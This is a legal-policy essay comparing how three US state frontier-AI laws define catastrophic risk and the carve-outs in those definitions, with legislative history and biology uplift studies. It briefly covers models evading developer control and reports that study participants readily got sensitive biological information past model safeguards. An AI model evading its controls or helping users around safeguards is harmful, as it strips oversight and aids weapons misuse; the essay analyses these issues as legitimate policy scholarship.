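# Carve-outs and exclusions in statutory definitions of catastrophic AI risk

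## The shared definition and where its limits sit

A frontier AI law places duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Three US states have enacted one. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and replaced its whole text in March 2026. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. All three statutes are organised around the term "catastrophic risk" and define it in almost the same words.

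Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". A large developer must publish a safety plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its assessments of that risk when it releases a model, submit summaries to the state of the risk from models it uses internally, and report certain incidents. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk, and California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against employees who warn of it.

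### The definition part by part

The wording here follows AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law in an archive of AI legislation. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's handling of a frontier model (its "development, storage, use, or deployment") will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also arise "from a single incident", and that incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

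- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that in a human would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

Lawmakers then took some risks back out. A risk does not count if it comes from:

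- information that the model outputs, where the same information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source that is not itself a foundation model;
- "lawful activity of the federal government";
- harm from a frontier model combined with other software, where the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

Under these definitions, a foundation model is an AI model with broad training data, a general-purpose design and many possible uses. It is a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

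"Foreseeable and material" requires some degree of likelihood and seriousness but doesn't specify a number, and the definition section explains neither word. Companies therefore make the first judgement. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe its own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

The four kinds of handling cover a model's whole life. To deploy a model means to make it available to a third party, so "use" covers a model the company keeps for itself. "Storage" covers a model that nobody is running. The obvious worry there is theft, because whoever copies a model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine its output) has the model.

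The definition requires the developer's model to contribute materially to the harm, though it need not be the only cause. Two of the earlier texts, California's failed SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE Act, used "caused or materially enabled" instead. Material contribution seems easier to establish, since a model can contribute to an attack that the attacker might have managed without it.

An incident must cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. The two kinds of harm can't be combined to reach a threshold, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither. Serious injuries count equally with deaths, but summaries tend to omit them. For example, the synopsis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a California hearing on 11 September 2025, shortens the human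 threshold to "more than 50 deaths". Property may be tangible or intangible, although a separate provision excludes falls in share value.

The list of conduct makes the definition specific to AI. A model that helps with a weapon can qualify even if it works under close human direction, but for cyberattacks and crimes it must act essentially alone. To explain the list, the committee's staff wrote that each item describes something that needed expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. They contrasted a search engine, which might point a user towards literature on deadly pathogens, with a model that can combine that literature and guide the user through making a new pathogen.

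New York and Illinois repeat all of this in substance, with the exclusions in the same order. The amended New York law, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, writes the numbers in words and uses different numerals for the clauses. The enacted Illinois text, Public Act 104-0538, is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, compares the three statutes and calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

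Related definitions differ slightly between states. In Illinois, giving a third party access to a model mainly for research does not count as deploying it, whereas California and New York exempt access only if it is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

### Three kinds of limit

This definition's limits take three forms: express exclusions, built-in limits and exemptions of whole actors. A reader who looks only for the words "does not include" will miss most of what the definition leaves out.

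The clauses on public information, federal activity and other software are express exclusions. Under each clause, a particular kind of risk does not count as catastrophic, even if it would otherwise meet the definition.

Built-in limits are the conditions of the definition itself, which leave harms out without naming them. Suppose a frontier model could coach a novice through making a nerve agent, and the developer can foresee an attack on a railway station that would kill 60 people. The definition counts this as a catastrophic risk. If the likely toll were 45 dead and injured, the risk would fall below the threshold. If the 60 deaths would come from 60 separate poisonings over a year, no single incident would reach it. If they would come from bad medical advice that doctors reviewed and followed, the model's conduct would not be on the definition's list. An express exclusion would apply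 only if the model's instructions matched something already in a published handbook.

The rule on share value is harder to classify, but it belongs with the built-in limits because it lowers the figure that a developer compares with $1 billion and removes no category of risk from the definition. The committee's analysis lists it as a fourth exclusion. The New York and Illinois statutes put it in a separate provision, under which loss of value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property.

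The computing threshold also limits the definition. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations cannot create a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, however dangerous it is. Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued against SB 53 that small firms can build risky models too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. In their joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, they described the bill as covering only models from companies with at least $500 million in revenue. That overstates the revenue test, because smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report. The objection is stronger when applied to the computing threshold, and the legislature partly conceded it by finding in SB 53 that models from smaller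 companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation.

Some exemptions cover whole actors, regardless of what their models might do. The clearest example is New York's amended RAISE Act, which exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are engaged in academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a New York consortium for shared research computing. The first RAISE Act had a similar carve-out for universities doing academic research, but it worked by excluding them from the definition of "large developers", the only group with duties under the act. Illinois enacted no university exemption, and SB 53's definitions contain none.

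The university exemption probably excludes very little for now. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both paired the 10^26 threshold with a training cost above $100 million, which suggests roughly how much a university would have to spend before it needed an exemption. The consortium is more likely to need one, since its purpose is to pool computing power.

The New York and Illinois statutes may contain a further exemption in their definition of "person". Both define the term as an individual, a company or one of several similar bodies, ending the list with "any other nongovernmental organization". Only a person can be a frontier developer, so a public agency that trained its own frontier model would seem to fall outside both laws, whether or not its activity was federal or lawful.

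### Five texts in two years

The shared definition comes from SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024 and that never became law. Its term was "critical harm", and AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that the wording was much looser. The bill covered "mass casualties", without giving a number, or at least $500 million of damage. It counted a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure as well as a single one, and it included a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. It already had exclusions, including earlier versions of two that are now law: one for information reasonably accessible to an ordinary person from other sources, and one for harm through other software.

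Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the passages of his veto message that the committee later quoted, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. In those passages, he did not dispute the description of the harms. He then convened a group of academics and policy experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which reported in June 2025.

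New York's legislature passed the first RAISE Act in the same month. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The text had no single-incident wording and no list of exclusions. When another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or safeguards could have prevented or reduced the harm. The act also barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

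Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was meanwhile moving through the California legislature, also without express exclusions. *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, summarises the 8 July version and mentions no exclusions. In that version, "catastrophic risk" required more than 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, arising from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The harm had to involve a "dangerous capability", which included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so a model that only helped a human hacker would have qualified.

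The definition had reached its present form by the 5 September 2025 version of the bill. The casualty threshold had fallen from more than 100 to more than 50, which widened the definition, but nearly all the other changes narrowed it. The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" had been removed, a tighter list of conduct inside the definition had replaced the list of capabilities, and the express exclusions and the share-value rule had been added. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

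The only reason the committee's September analysis gives for this package is that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". That phrase covers a long list of changes, from the loss of mandatory audits to a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), repeats the list, and neither analysis links any exclusion to a particular opponent. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, and the three trade groups behind the joint letter opposed it unless amended. In the passages that both analyses print, those three groups thanked Wiener for recent improvements without mentioning the exclusions, and still asked for a further limit on responsibility for models that unaffiliated companies modify. Lobbying by some or all of these groups is the likely origin of the exclusions,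 but the legislative record does not show who asked for which ones.

The working group had recommended that policymakers concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines, and the committee presented the whole definition as a way of doing that. The exclusion for publicly accessible information fits this idea well, but the idea does not explain why the definition excludes lawful federal activity and lost share value. Those two exclusions also have no counterpart in SB 1047, whereas the clauses on public information and other software revise language Wiener had used the year before.

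New York then moved to California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed its replacement, bill S8828, on 27 March 2026. The replacement repealed the earlier article entirely and made the definition broader in some respects and narrower in others. A disaster now needs about half as many casualties to count, and a model's evasion of control is now a separate way to meet the definition, which it was not under the first act's definition of critical harm. But the disaster must be a single incident, and it must fall outside exclusions that the first act did not contain. The rule on unsupervised conduct now covers only cyberattacks and four named crimes, whereas the first act covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. In September 2025 the California committee had described the two states' bills as defining the relevant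 risks "similarly", but their exclusions were not similar until New York replaced its act.

The Illinois legislature adopted SB 315 on 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Illinois went further than the other two states on enforcement by requiring annual independent audits of large developers, but it did not change the definition.

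| Text | Status | Threshold | Single-incident wording | Express exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | Mass casualties (no number), or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | None; includes a "series of cyberattacks" | Information reasonably accessible to an ordinary person; other software, without material contribution; harm that the developer's own handling of the model did not cause or materially enable |
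| RAISE Act as first passed (New York) | Signed December 2025; since repealed and replaced | 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | None | None; separate rule on harm by another person |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | "Arising from a single incident" | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; other software, without material contribution |
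| Amended RAISE Act (New York) | Signed 27 March 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed 6 July 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

### How the definition could change

No comparable federal law existed when Pritzker signed SB 315. WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) quotes his complaint that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass one. All three statutes nonetheless provide for one by letting a state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead. The substitution covers only incident reporting in California and New York, but in Illinois it can extend to the whole act if the federal standard also requires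 independent audits. The federal reporting rules must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, but no state requires the federal measure to copy its definition. A federal text with its own exclusions could therefore displace the state wording for some purposes.

The three states have also scheduled reviews of their laws. California, where the shared wording originated, requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Catastrophic risk" is not among those terms, and no California agency must review its exclusions. The agencies in New York and Illinois must publish annual reports, from 2028 and 2029 respectively, with any recommended updates to their state's act as a whole, which could include the exclusions.

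## The exclusion for publicly accessible information

The definitions of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois all exclude risk from information that the public can already get elsewhere. The rationale is that a chatbot adds little danger by repeating a poison recipe that anyone can read in a library. The exclusion is hard to apply because a model rarely repeats a source word for word, and the laws define only one of the key terms.

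In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the exclusion covers "information that a frontier model outputs" on two conditions. The information must be "otherwise publicly accessible" in a form that is "substantially similar", and the public source must be something "other than a foundation model". The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly adopted the same words.

### What each phrase covers

"Information" most obviously means text, such as explanations and instructions. It also seems to include computer code and diagrams, since the laws set no limit on format. It does not include the model itself. If a company publishes its model's weights or has them stolen, the model did not output those weights, so the company cannot invoke the exclusion merely because similar weights are already on the internet. It could still invoke the exclusion for any public information that the released copies output.

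"Otherwise" means by a route that does not pass through the model. None of the three laws specifies how easy that route must be. A free web page plainly qualifies, and a journal article behind a paywall probably does too, since anyone can pay. A leaked government document on an obscure forum is less certain, but it would probably count because the clause does not require lawful publication. A human expert probably would not count, because although experts are sources other than foundation models, an expert who would refuse to help with a weapon is not publicly accessible for that purpose.

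The laws also set no date for the comparison. Catastrophic risk concerns the future, so the sensible date is the day the developer assesses the risk, which for a new model is usually before release. If a journal later publishes the same material, the developer can leave the risk out of its next assessment.

The phrase "substantially similar form" requires comparing how information is presented as well as the facts themselves. A developer has to find a public source that resembles the model's answer, whereas without the word "form" it could argue that it was enough for each fact behind the answer to have been published somewhere. The least settled question in the clause is how close the resemblance must be.

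The only defined term is "foundation model", and its definition includes no minimum amount of computing power, so even a small, cheap general-purpose chatbot does not count as a public source. Books, websites, lectures and ordinary search results do count. Specialised AI tools apparently count too. A model trained only on protein structures would probably fail the "broad data set" test, and a developer could then treat its published predictions as a public source.

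Summaries of the clause sometimes omit the requirement that the source be something other than a foundation model. The *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, shortens the clause to "from another source". That wording would let a developer point to a rival's chatbot, which the enacted text prevents.

A weakness of the enacted text is that it removes foundation models from the comparison but not the text they have already produced. Once a user posts instructions written by a model on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model. A regulator could reply that the information is not "otherwise" accessible if it reached the website from the same model. That reply is weaker if the instructions came from a different company's model, and weaker still if nobody can tell who or what wrote them.

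### How the baseline changed after SB 1047

SB 1047 used a different baseline for what a person could find or do without the model. According to AGORA's copy of the bill, harm from a model's information was not critical harm if the same information was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" without using a covered model or a derivative of one. A covered model was, broadly, one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Derivatives were copies and lightly modified versions.

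| Text | Who must be able to reach the information | Must the form be similar? | AI models that do not count as a public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "An ordinary person", reasonably | No | Covered models and their derivatives |
| RAISE Act as first passed | No exclusion for public information | – | – |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | The public, with no further description | Yes, "substantially" | All foundation models |

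The phrase "ordinary person" could be read in two ways. Information might have counted as inaccessible if a layperson would not know what to search for or could not follow the jargon, or it might have counted as accessible as long as a layperson could obtain the document, even without understanding it. The word "accessible" favours the second reading, while "reasonably" gives some support to the first. California's legislators widened the exclusion by dropping both "reasonably" and "ordinary person", so a paper that only a virologist would think to look for can now count as public. The new requirement that the public information be in a similar form partly offsets this, because a lay explanation of that paper may not be similar enough to it for the exclusion to apply.

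The change in which AI models count as public sources went the other way. Under SB 1047, a general-purpose chatbot below the covered threshold counted as one. Suppose a $90 million model, which the bill would not have covered, could explain a dangerous procedure more clearly than any book. If another company then released a covered model with the same ability, harm from its explanation would not have been critical harm, because an ordinary person could already get that explanation from the uncovered model. Each improvement in small models could therefore have extended the exclusion to more of what large models could do. Improvements in covered models could not have had this effect, because the bill did not count covered models as public sources.

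Falling computing prices would have strengthened this effect. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill, notes that a state agency could have updated the computing threshold after 2027 but not the monetary one. As prices fell, increasingly capable models would have cost less than $100 million to train and so would have entered the baseline.

SB 53 ends this by removing every foundation model from the comparison. This departs from a strict test of marginal risk, which holds a developer responsible only for the danger its own model adds. If ten companies offer equally capable models, the tenth adds little danger, but if each could subtract what the other nine offer, none would have to assess the danger that all ten create together. The departure seems justified, particularly because SB 53 mainly requires companies to assess and disclose risks and does not forbid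 them to release a model.

New York's first RAISE Act had no such exclusion. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a developer could still have argued that instructions copied from a library book were not a "substantial factor" in what an attacker did, but that argument would have concerned the causes of a particular harm. The SB 53 exclusion applies earlier, when a developer assesses risks, and lets it leave out a whole kind of risk. Nothing in the first RAISE Act would have stopped a developer from citing other companies' models as proof that its own had made no difference.

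### Information and conduct

The exclusion has little effect on what a model does on its own. California and New York define an AI model as a system that generates "outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments", so an output can be an action, such as a command that shuts down a pump. The exclusion covers only a risk "from" information that the model outputs. If an unsupervised model breaks into a hospital's network, the harm comes from the break-in, even if every technique the model used is in a textbook.

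The same applies to evasion of control. A model might draw on published research about how companies monitor their systems, but the danger comes from the evasion itself. Fraud is a closer case because theft by false pretense consists largely of words, but a lie tailored to one victim is not publicly available in a similar form.

In practice, this exclusion matters for weapons advice. It makes no difference for hacking advice, much of which is already on the internet, because the definition leaves out cyberattacks that a human directs, whether or not the advice was public.

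### Between copying and advising

Model answers are often closer to advice than to a copy of a document. For example, a model might draw on twenty papers, each containing one harmless-looking part of a procedure, and join the parts into a plan that is not itself public, even though every fact in it is. A developer will conclude that the exclusion applies if it compares the answer with public sources fact by fact, but that it does not apply if it compares the answer as a whole.

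The exclusion is better read as comparing the model's whole answer, rather than each fact in it, with public sources. It applies only if the information that the model outputs is publicly accessible in a similar form, and no public source contains the plan in that form. This reading also fits the California committee staff's contrast between a search engine and a model that combines what the search finds. Comparing fact by fact would leave the weapons provision with little effect, because most scientific knowledge has already been published in pieces.

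Translation is more likely to fall within the exclusion. A faithful English version of a Russian handbook has the same content in the same order, and a reader could get it from a human translator. Simplification is harder to classify. A model that rewrites a specialist paper for a reader with no scientific training keeps the facts but lets many more people use them. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to consider what an ordinary person could reasonably access. Under SB 53, the developer must decide whether a plain-language version has a "substantially similar form", and could defend either answer.

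The case for applying the exclusion is weakest for tailored troubleshooting, in which a user describes what went wrong and the model works out the likely fault. A manual may state the general principle, but nobody has published an answer to that user's problem. Models already do this well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. The leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialisms.

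Tacit skill is know-how that people learn by practice and rarely write down. If a model could teach it, the exclusion would usually not apply, because no published text would contain the model's advice. Video complicates this, since a published recording of a technician at work is a public source and may show a movement better than written instructions. In a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI models and novices without them both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

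### Whether "expert-level assistance" already does this work

A developer needs the exclusion only if its model falls under the weapons item in the list of conduct, which requires "expert-level assistance". A model that recites public facts may not be giving expert-level assistance. A library that lends out an expert's textbook does not give such assistance, and arguably neither does a model that prints a page of it. If so, the exclusion repeats a limit already in the list.

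But "expert-level" describes the quality of the help, whereas the exclusion depends on whether the content is available elsewhere. A model might give professional-quality guidance that closely follows a published manual, which would meet the weapons item but then be removed by the exclusion. A model might also reveal an elementary fact that nobody has published, in which case the exclusion would not apply, but the help would not be expert-level. Courts generally try to give every clause some effect, and the example of the published manual shows that the exclusion can have an effect without cancelling the weapons item.

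The laws do not specify which kind of expert sets the level, and both a doctoral student and a veteran weapons scientist are experts compared with the public. Zhang and colleagues offer one possible standard. They had expert scores for four sets of biology questions, and novices using AI models outscored the experts on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI help, so the comparison favors the novices if they had more time. Even so, the result suggests that models from 2025 could already provide expert-level help with written problems.

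The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill proposed by Representative Jay Obernolte (text dated 22 July 2026), comes close to merging the two tests. It keeps the state exclusion word for word, but in the list of conduct it replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". This widens the definition in one respect, because unpublished assistance would count even if it were below expert level.

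The new phrase may also bring back the problem with SB 1047's baseline, because it lacks the words "other than a foundation model". A developer could argue that help is publicly available whenever a rival's chatbot offers it to everyone. The help would then not be listed conduct, and the exclusion's stricter rule about sources would never apply. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from one of the bill's sponsors, uses the phrase "assistance not otherwise publicly available", which does not settle the question. Congress could still correct the wording, since LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925*, lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

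### What uplift studies have found

Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than at the baseline. Researchers measure it by giving one group access to AI models and another group only the internet. The internet-only group has almost exactly the exclusion's baseline, which is public sources without foundation models.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public trial of laboratory work of this kind. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The team randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. The first group could use search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube and read-only forums, but the team blocked its access to AI models. The second had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched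 off. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no written procedures, and received training only in safety and how to use AI models.

The participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people with the internet alone (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

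The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect, so the team pooled the results from all five tasks after the trial. It estimated that access to models multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a slight disadvantage, no effect and more than a doubling. Other results also suggested a benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, more of the people with models succeeded, and they completed cell culture about six days sooner.

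The trial gives some support to the idea that the internet is a serious baseline for judging what AI models add. Five novices completed the core sequence without AI help, and the models of the time did not clearly improve on that. The models struggled most with molecular cloning, where they often supplied the wrong sequences and materials.

However, the trial measured what people achieved, whereas the exclusion depends on what information a model outputs. A model could give unpublished information to someone who lacks the skill to use it. It could also raise a novice's chances by showing them a page from a public manual at the right moment. Low uplift is therefore better evidence that a risk is not "material" than that the exclusion applies.

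Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on written and computer-based problems. Across eight sets of tasks, biology novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 57 participants worked for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Ten had no science background and alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each worked under only one condition.

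The two results are compatible, since a person can answer questions about a procedure correctly and still fail to carry it out. The larger figure shows that internet access does not give novices the same practical command of a subject as access to a model. It is also evidence against comparing fact by fact, because participants with only the internet did far worse even though much of what they needed was presumably in print.

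In a task directly relevant to the clause, researchers in the same study gave novices the published paper behind a difficult virology problem. They describe the task as closer to interpreting a paper than to searching the literature from scratch, and suggest that supplying the paper probably left less room for uplift.

If they are right, part of a model's value to a novice may lie in finding the right source. A novice who does not know that the paper exists may make little progress unless a model supplies its contents. Yet the exclusion would leave out the risk from that output, because the information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form.

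Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic ran its own trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models with novices and found notable uplift on acquiring biological weapons. This finding contributed to the company's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues also note that earlier uplift studies tended to be very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

These results all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they do not show how far today's models exceed public sources. Two findings by Zhang's team suggest that the results may understate even what 2025 models could do. Models working alone often outperformed novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available help. Also, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. A developer that relied on an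 old uplift study to invoke the exclusion would have a weak case, because its new model may combine and explain material that earlier models could not.

### The case for the exclusion

The main argument for the exclusion is that an AI company's safety measures cannot remove published information from circulation. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explained the earlier clause similarly, stating that critical harm "only includes marginal risks, not bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable". If companies had to assess every danger in public knowledge, their reports would fill up with risks that would exist without the companies, and regulators would find it harder to spot new ones.

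This argument works well for near-copies of public material but less well for synthesis and coaching, where the model supplies something the handbook lacks. The current wording mostly reflects that distinction, provided that developers treat "form" as a real requirement.

Another argument for the exclusion is that it protects the free circulation of knowledge. A biology lecturer who posts clear videos has no legal duty to assess whether viewers might misuse them. If similar explanations from a model counted as creating a catastrophic risk, developers might make their models refuse ordinary questions from students and doctors. The comparison is imperfect, because a lecturer does not answer follow-up questions in private, at any hour, from anyone who asks. A human tutor who coached someone through building a weapon would face scrutiny even if each lesson came from a textbook. The fear of over-refusal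 was also stronger under SB 1047, which, unlike SB 53, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The exclusion matters especially to developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers cannot filter answers or withdraw the model once copies have spread. If public facts counted against them, almost any capable open model might appear to pose a catastrophic risk, because its capability depends partly on broad scientific knowledge. The exclusion lets developers focus on what the model adds to information that is already public.

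Developers could reasonably ask for the exclusion to count open models as public sources. Once an open model is on thousands of computers, it will remain available, and a second model with the same abilities arguably changes nothing. SB 53 still does not count the first model, so the second developer has to assess a danger that it did not start. Counting open models would be worse, because one careless release could then excuse every later developer, including those that keep their models closed and could have installed safeguards.

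### Accessible is not the same as usable

The main objection to the exclusion is that getting access to dangerous information has never been the only obstacle to using it. A person also has to know which document to look for, recognise which of several conflicting accounts is right, understand it and apply it. Dangerous material can be in scientific journals for decades without helping anyone who lacks the training to do those things. A model can remove several of these obstacles without disclosing new facts, and the word "accessible" covers none of them.

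Defenders of the clause can reply that a tailored explanation is not in a "substantially similar form" to a journal article, so the exclusion doesn't cover it. This is right for most coaching, but doubtful for plain-language rewriting and wrong where the obstacle was finding the document. Defenders can also cite the laboratory trial, in which nearly everyone failed at the practical work whatever information they had. But that reply depends on how good models were in 2025, and the exclusion has no provision for adjusting as they improve.

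The developer makes the first judgement about what is public, and it could exclude a great deal of information by comparing it with public sources one fact at a time. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. Since the meaning of "form" in the exclusion is not yet settled, a company that openly adopted the fact-by-fact reading would have a plausible defence.

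A legislature could narrow the exclusion by combining language from the two California texts, restoring SB 1047's "reasonably" and "ordinary person" while keeping SB 53's requirement of similar form and its rule about foundation models. The exclusion would then apply only where a layperson could reasonably find much the same information without AI. It would still cover a recipe that is easy to search for, but a developer could no longer rely on a paper that only a specialist would know how to find.

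## The exclusion for lawful federal government activity

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) also excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. It defines none of those words, and New York and Illinois copied them unchanged. A company that sells a frontier model to the US military, an intelligence agency or a federal laboratory can therefore omit from its risk assessment any harm that these customers might lawfully do with it.

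### What the exclusion removes and what it leaves in

A legislature might want this exclusion to cover government work on nuclear weapons. Federal laboratories design and maintain US warheads, and a model that gave their physicists expert-level help would fall under the first item on the list of conduct. Without the exclusion, the developer might have to treat that help as a catastrophic risk. Military hacking raises the same problem, because the list covers any unsupervised cyberattack, whether or not it would be a crime.

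The exclusion has no national security condition, so it covers the tax and weather services as fully as the army. But the risk must come "from" the lawful activity. If a federal agency lawfully keeps a copy of a model on its servers and foreign spies steal it, the danger comes from the theft and what the thieves do next. If a model escapes the control of the officials running it, the danger comes from the escape, which is not something the government did.

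A developer could reply that the model would not have escaped if the government had not lawfully deployed it. On that reading, the exclusion would cover every loss of control over a model in federal use. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the narrower reading of the exclusion.

The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity, or any activity by foreign governments, including allies, or by state and local bodies, such as a city police force or a state health laboratory. The National Guard can serve under a governor or the president, so whether the exclusion covers a unit might depend on who commands it at the time. A developer that sells one model to the Pentagon and the British Ministry of Defence for the same purpose could ignore the risk from the American use but would have to assess the risk from the British one. This difference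 in treatment does not depend on how dangerous the use is, which suggests that the clause exists to keep states from interfering with federal activity.

For most models, the exclusion removes only a small part of the risk from the definition, because the same model also serves companies and the public. It removes much more for a model built only for the government, such as Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security users.

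### Who decides what is lawful

None of the three laws names anyone to decide whether a federal activity is lawful. The developer has to judge first, and in advance, because catastrophic risk concerns future harm. If it gets this wrong, the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, and a court would then decide. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect a developer that relied on an agency's written legal assurance.

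Developers often know very little about what the government does with their models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's limits on military use as purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the defence department used its models. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

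The word "lawful" also leaves open which law applies. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes reports that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A president's lawyers might approve such an operation under US law while other countries consider it a breach of the United Nations Charter. A state court would probably look mainly to US law, but the exclusion does not limit it to US law.

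Views of what is lawful can also change after the fact. From 2006, a special surveillance court repeatedly approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. In 2015, a federal appeals court held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress had never authorised the programme. A developer that knew of the programme in 2010 would almost certainly have called it lawful.

The meaning of "lawful use" was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to the district court's account of the undisputed facts, the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, department head Pete Hegseth ordered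 officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's reasons for refusing both uses applied even if they were lawful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may lawfully buy some kinds of personal data, and a model could combine millions of these records into profiles that human analysts could never have compiled. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons.

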